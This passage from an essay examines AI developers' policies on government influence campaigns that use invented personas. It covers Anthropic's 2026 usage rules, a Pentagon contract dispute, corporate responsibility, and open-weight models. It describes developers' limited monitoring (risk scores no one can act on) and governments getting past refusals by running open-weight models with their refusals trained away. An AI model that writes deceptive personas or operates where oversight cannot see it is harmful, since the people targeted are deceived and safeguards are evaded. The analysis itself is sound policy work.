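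Two of the 2026 changes should help those reviewers. Anthropic now bans building the tools as well as running the campaign. It may also limit or end a customer's access when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous policy required it to learn of one. Suspicion is a low standard of proof for cutting off a business, but firms that sell fake accounts rarely admit to it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also covers contractors who get Claude through cloud providers or authorised resellers. A firm that built A's personas with an ordinary commercial account would break the policy even if A's defence ministry had an exception for its own use.

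No AI developer's published takedown seems to name a democratic government as the operator. Anthropic named officials of the United Arab Emirates and three Iranian institutions. Where the operators worked in democracies, the companies named private firms or individuals. These included STOIC and the French advertising agency that ran fake news sites. In 2025, OpenAI also banned accounts it linked to a Philippine marketing company, which had generated comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Social media platforms have gone further. Facebook's parent company linked networks it removed to people associated with the French military in 2020 and the American military in 2022.

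Social media companies can do this because a fake account has to appear on their own platform, whoever wrote its posts. A developer sees much less. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring can't block anything. The judge in California described the usage policy for military work as purely a contractual limit. If the Pentagon used a model for persuasion on its own systems, the developer would probably never know, so the absence of democratic governments from the takedown reports is very weak evidence that they don't use these models that way.

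### Whether an exception for friends is partisan

If Anthropic bans Iran's propagandists and permits A's, Iran will say the company objects to the user and not the practice. The company has some defence, since it exposed officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. But it has not publicly had to decide a case involving its own government.

An exception would also make enforcement harder. Companies rely on outside researchers and on one another to find fake accounts, and a tip from outsiders led Anthropic to the Russian operator in Bangui. Suppose Anthropic had quietly approved A's personas, and a researcher in C reported the invented nurse. Anthropic's investigators could close A's account and break the contract, or leave it open and mislead the researcher. They might not know about the exception, because A would want few people to know. Facebook would also be looking for the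 nurse's account, because its rules forbid fake accounts regardless of who runs them.

Defenders can reply that companies often treat governments differently. Police forces buy equipment that nobody else may own, and it is reasonable to trust an agency more if a legislature and courts can check what it does. This is a good argument for letting a democracy use a model to analyse foreign intelligence, where the main worry is that officials will abuse their power at home. It is a weak argument for the personas, because the oversight that justifies A's exception does almost nothing to protect the voters in C whom the personas deceive.

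### Whether companies should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military a critical system and then keeping control over lawful uses of it.

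Part of this is right. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, told a court that the company's leaders had said officials would need to call in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander should have to wait on the phone for a supplier during an attack. Elected governments also answer to voters, unlike Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He seems to agree, since he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

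But a company that states its limits before a contract begins leaves the government free to buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did, so it isn't exercising a veto. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract. Developers would have something like a veto only if every capable one refused, and in 2026 most accepted.

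The word "lawful" also protects people less than it seems to. International law may not even forbid A from spreading falsehoods about B's allies, and American law treats clandestine military influence work as a traditional military activity. Nobody seems to have shown that the campaign against Chinese vaccines broke American law. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer would probably have had no contractual grounds to stop its model from writing the campaign's posts.

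The appeal to democracy is also weaker when voters know nothing about the policy. If A's legislature had openly debated and approved the use of invented personas abroad, a company that refused to help would be opposing its fellow citizens' decision. It could still refuse, as a printer may turn down a government poster, but it would owe them a better explanation. When a minister approves the personas in secret, a company that refuses is opposing one official's judgement, and it may be the only party outside the government able to object.

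### What suppliers answer for

Dennis Thompson's tests of responsibility ask whether a person contributed to an outcome and acted without ignorance or compulsion. They apply to suppliers as well as to ministers. A developer that sells a general model to A's foreign ministry, which then uses it to write for fake accounts, is in roughly the position of a company that sold the ministry its computers. It contributed but had no particular reason to expect that use. A developer that trains a model to keep up a false identity for weeks, or removes its reluctance to pose as a human, knows what the product is for and shares the blame for what it does.

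Most real contracts fall between these cases. A developer with an "any lawful use" clause and no access to the customer's prompts won't know about particular messages. But it chose to accept those terms, and US Special Operations Command has openly sought AI agents for influence operations. A company that has read that request can't claim to be surprised if a military customer uses its model that way. Thompson holds officials responsible for what they should have known, and it seems fair to hold a large company's executives to the same standard.

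If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model, the company would have had a partial excuse for what followed. A company that drops its ban because it wants the contract has no such excuse, even if losing the contract would be expensive, because an arms maker could justify any sale that way.

### Open-weight models

A government that can't get a developer's permission can use an open-weight model without it. Developers of these models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can use them privately. Meta forbids Llama users to spread disinformation, but once an agency has downloaded the files, Meta can't see how it uses them or cut off its access.

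Writing Facebook comments doesn't require the most capable model on the market, so an operation that switched to an open-weight model would lose only a little persuasive power. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small open-weight Llama model trained to persuade did at least as well as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model.

The extra expense is also modest. Suppose the model must process 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for each of the personas' 40,000 daily replies. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, the daily total of 200 million would cost $200, or $73,000 over a year. If A also needs five engineers at $200,000 each to run its own system, the commercial developers' refusal has raised its yearly bill by about a million dollars. That is half a per cent of the $209 million that the Pentagon requested for its information support operations in 2026.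 An increase of that size might deter a small agency or a struggling contractor, but not a large military.

A developer's refusal to sell could make the operation worse. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, but an open-weight model whose operators had trained away its refusals would have complied. A developer that stays involved might therefore prevent the worst messages. This is a serious argument for selling to A, but it holds only if the developer keeps the safeguards in place and someone can see the results. A developer gives up most of that advantage if its contract permits every lawful use on a system it can't monitor.

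The developer's refusal does some good even if it doesn't stop the campaign. A has to assign its own engineers, each of whom may object or talk to a journalist, and its officials have to tell a minister why the usual supplier refused. The developer also keeps a rule it can apply to everyone, which helps the next time it closes an account like the Istanbul company's.

A sensible contract could let A's officials use the developer's model to translate, study B's campaign, draft signed corrections, and run a chatbot that identifies itself as one. It would prohibit personas that pose as private citizens. The parties would agree on this ban before the work begins, so that nobody has to ask for permission during it. An independent body could keep the records that the developer isn't cleared to see.

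The developer could also publish a list of every restriction it has lifted for any government, without naming the agencies or their operations. That would follow Thompson's advice to make the rules public while keeping particular secrets. Anthropic could then settle the argument about "for example" with one sentence, and people in C would know whether the company's ban on fake accounts protects them from A as well as from B.
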